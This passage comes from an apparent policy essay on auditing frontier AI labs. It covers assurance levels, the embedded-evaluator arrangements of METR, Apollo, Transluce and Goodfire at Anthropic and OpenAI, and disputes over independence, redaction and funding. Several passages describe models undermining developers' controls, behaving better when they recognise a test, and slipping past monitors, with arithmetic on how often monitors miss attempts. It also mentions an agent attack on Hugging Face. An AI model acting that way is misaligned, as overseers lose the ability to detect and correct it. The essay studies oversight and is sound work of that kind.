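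| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if the company's information is right | Some non-public access, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes, it matched the best practice of early 2026 |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | More internal information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | Much the same, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Access across the company's systems and decision-making | No |
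| AAL-4 | That the company is not hiding anything important | Enough to rule out significant deception | No |

The second lab in the original example, which tested an unfinished model for four days, might do quite well at AAL-1. If its model behaved well in the tests and the lab supplied accurate documents, the auditor would have little to object to. At AAL-2, the auditor would look at how the lab decides to launch and would probably notice that the lab had set the launch date before testing began.

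Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. A lab can change a model or its safeguards within days, so a customer who sees a months-old certificate on the lab's website learns little about the current model.

Several of the authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the difficulties well, but they would also gain from more audits.

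A more basic objection is that there may not yet be much to audit. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate risks as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. This seems right for the hardest questions, such as whether a model would resist its developers. It is less convincing for simple ones, such as how many days the testers had, which an auditor can find out without new scientific methods.

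### What should an evaluator look at?

Until recently, labs often gave outsiders only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing under these conditions misses some of the worst risks. A misaligned model could do damage while only the lab's own staff are using it. Risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the lab monitors it everywhere it runs. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

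Apollo Research therefore recommends assessing the whole later part of training. Evaluators would examine saved versions of the model from that period, the tasks it practised on, the behaviour that earned rewards and what the developer did when something looked wrong. The developer's response to warnings is the best evidence of its actual safety practice. If two labs see the same odd behaviour, one might stop to find the cause while the other adjusts the test until the behaviour disappears, and both could later publish the same good score.

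Apollo Research is now trying this approach at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to investigate: whether training encourages a model to undermine its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so during use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The investigators can't settle these separately. For example, if monitors would notice one attempt in ten, they would miss all of a model's five attempts 59 per cent of the time. A clean record from inside the company would therefore be very weak evidence that the model had made no attempts until somebody had tested the monitors.

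### Two pledges of employee-like access

Evaluators have to work inside the lab to answer such questions. In September 2026 Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". These *embedded evaluators* would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how models are trained as well as the results. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not its rivals followed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

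Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR employees got company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The six may not share what they learn with the rest of METR, because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors.

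OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares what each evaluator may see and publish.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish or produce |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools and systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove material in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
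| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports. It can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information |
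| METR at OpenAI | Saved models and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | An assessment of misbehaviour in that run, with METR choosing what to look for |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models, using its own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published along the way |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's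 team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a launch may well decide not to contact the evaluators, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and praises the choice of partners. But OpenAI's announcement presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

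For two months, an investor comparing the labs' pledges would have seen little difference between them. The difference became visible only because the evaluators published their terms. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", and Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This makes it harder for a lab to take credit for an embedded evaluator while hiding how little the evaluator was allowed to see.

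### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much outsiders miss. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2 and a figure above 2 described as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, faster AI research is one of the dangers the report was supposed to assess, and the public wording made it sound more distant.

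METR's review of another section revealed a more worrying gap. That section concluded that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR agreed, but mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough, and it gave much less credit to safeguards and training. It also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. After reading the unpublished material, including examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded, METR judged the monitoring weaker than the public version suggested, as 春夏冬 reports. It recommended that Anthropic release four of the redacted pieces of information.

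In both cases, the private evidence made Anthropic look somewhat less safe than the public evidence did, though Anthropic did let METR say so. Two cases from one lab can't show how common such gaps are. Other labs may have larger ones that nobody has been able to find.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning more directly. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

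METR's criticisms are good evidence that it isn't simply siding with Anthropic, even though none of them delayed a launch. An evaluator mainly concerned with being invited back would have kept quiet about the threshold. A sceptic could still point out that METR accepted the reassuring conclusion in each of the later reviews and disputed only how Anthropic had reached it.

The public can't check METR's own judgement nearly as well. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider power than it has under the October terms. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. The *Independent Assessment* concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3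 to 3 times the old rate still plausible, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would itself do harm, but outsiders can't tell whether it justified every deletion.

### Friends, tokens and thirty-five people

Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* before it began and answered the title question "No." METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that the comparison with bank supervisors is therefore badly misleading. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers over the bank.

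This objection is stronger than it might seem from METR's record of criticism. Friends can criticise one another's methods sharply and still give each other the benefit of the doubt about motives, and an evaluator has to judge motives when a lab says it skipped a test by accident. But few people understand how labs train frontier models, and most of them have worked at a lab or know people who do. Excluding them all would leave independent evaluators who were easy to fool.

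Cotra proposes making evaluators show their evidence. If outside scientists can read the data and methods, they can judge whether an evaluator was too lenient, and a lab gains less by choosing a friendly one. This works only as far as the lab allows evaluators to share the evidence. After the redactions in November, outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement about difficult scientific questions, as Cotra had warned against.

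Gyges also objects that METR is far too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. The November assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Size matters less if evaluators can sample at random. Suppose a lab skips a tenth of the checks that its framework requires. An evaluator who picks 30 checks at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one skipped check, whether the lab was supposed to run 1,000 or 100,000. But if the lab skips only one in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The method also needs a complete list of the checks, which the lab keeps.

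METR can afford to grow. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments, raised over six months (METR). Gyges doubts that its funding is independent, though. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, and Gyges traces $10 million of its recent funding through a RAND programme to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. An evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would cost its donors a lot of money, even if they never tell it what to write.

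A lab can also end a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic chose to let METR in, and Gyges notes that METR's staff know they can be thrown out. An evaluator with the right to publish has some protection, because expelling it would make the lab look bad. But the lab could more quietly refuse awkward requests or not renew the contract. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit from 2028. That would make it harder to have no auditor, but a lab could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

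### Journalists as watchdogs

Labs can't expel journalists, who cost them nothing and need no contract. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary game theory in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* to ask whether press coverage could make developers careful without regulation. In their model, developers decide whether to pay for safety. Users decide whether to adopt the product, and can pay to consult the media first. Everyone tends to copy whoever is doing better. Safe development could survive unless the media were too unreliable, or consulting them or making the product safe cost too much.

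A simpler game with invented numbers shows where such thresholds come from. A lab earns 10 if customers buy its product, and being careful costs it 2. Customers buy when the press calls the lab careful, and the press is right with probability q. A careful lab can expect to make 10q − 2 and a careless one 10(1 − q), so being careful is more profitable only if the press is right more than 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how quickly this threshold rises.

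| Cost of being careful | All customers follow the press | Half do, and the rest buy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | 80% | Impossible |

If only a fifth of customers followed the press, even perfect reporting would barely cover the smallest of these costs. This is a problem for work on catastrophic risks, which is expensive and which few customers seem to read about before they buy.

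If the press succeeds in making careless labs rare, it also gives customers less reason to follow it. Suppose a customer gains 1 from a careful product and loses 10 from a careless one, and the press is right 90 per cent of the time. When one lab in twenty is careless, following the press beats buying without it by about 0.36, so it is worth a little effort. When one lab in a hundred is careless, customers do slightly better by ignoring the press, even if following it takes no effort, because they would lose more by avoiding good products than they would save by avoiding bad ones. Careless labs can then return. If most of the harm falls on other people, customers will stop following the press sooner.

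Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and Responsible AI Governance*, add regulators, who can also do their jobs well or badly, and let commentators report on them too. They conclude that someone has to manage the incentives and costs of producing good commentary. Journalism about AI labs is also limited because reporters depend mostly on leaks and on what the labs publish. Reporters could describe the shortfall in OpenAI's evaluator programme within two days because Apollo and Transluce had published their terms. Embedded evaluators can make press coverage more accurate, and the press can bring the evaluators' findings to customers who would never read a METR report.

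### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays?

Gujarat's reform is the obvious model for choosing evaluators, but it needs enough auditors to hold a lottery, and perhaps half a dozen organisations can now assess a frontier lab. An independent body could still assign evaluators and let a lab object to one over security or a conflict of interest, but the lab shouldn't make the final decision. OpenAI currently approves each member of Transluce's team, which is reasonable as a security check but would also let it exclude someone known for asking difficult questions.

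Evaluators have different policies on taking payment from labs. METR and Transluce take none for this work. Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee, refuses any fee that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from its evaluation (Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025)). Apollo's rules stop a lab from buying a particular result, but they don't remove the hope of repeat business, which is what corrupted Gujarat's auditors. Another problem is that an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a lab has a lot to lose by annoying it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

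A central pool would deal with both. Anthropic favours paying evaluators from a fund with several contributors or from government money, but neither exists, so for now it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for some evaluation work. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since a levy of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise about $67 million a year at its third-quarter rate, nearly as much as METR raised in its six months of fundraising. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)), and its proposal will be more credible if somebody else controls the money.

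Evaluators working inside a lab can make surprise checks with little effort. They could draw last month's test logs at random, without notice, and have a second organisation regrade some of them. But a second experiment in Gujarat, which ran alongside the one on auditors, suggests that they shouldn't rely on random checks alone. Duflo and colleagues doubled the number of inspections at some plants and chose the extra ones at random. Those plants became only slightly more compliant, because the regulator had already been sending its inspectors to the worst polluters. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) estimates that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. An embedded evaluator should probably spend most of its time on whatever looks suspicious, and keep some random checks so that no part of the lab can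 be sure it won't be checked.

Under Anthropic's terms, METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic decides whether a passage contains the kind of information that it may remove. Disputes over redactions need an independent judge, which could be a third party with security clearance. OpenAI already has part of such a system. A committee of its foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report and can hear complaints about redactions, but the foundation controls OpenAI, so the committee isn't really a third party. No one should be able to redact certain facts, such as the date on which evaluators received a model and the number of requests that the lab refused, because these wouldn't help competitors and investors would learn a good deal from them.

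Rotation is harder to arrange. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 inspections of factory working conditions. Inspectors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and also when the factory was paying for the visit. However, better trained and more experienced teams reported more violations, and an evaluator who has just learned how a lab trains its models is hard to replace. US bank regulators move their resident examiners to another bank every few years. Labs could replace two members of a six-person team every six months, so that nobody stays longer than eighteen months and four members already know the lab after each change. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at the labs, and before lab staff can become evaluators, since hoping for a job at a lab can bias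 an inspector almost as much as friendship with its staff.
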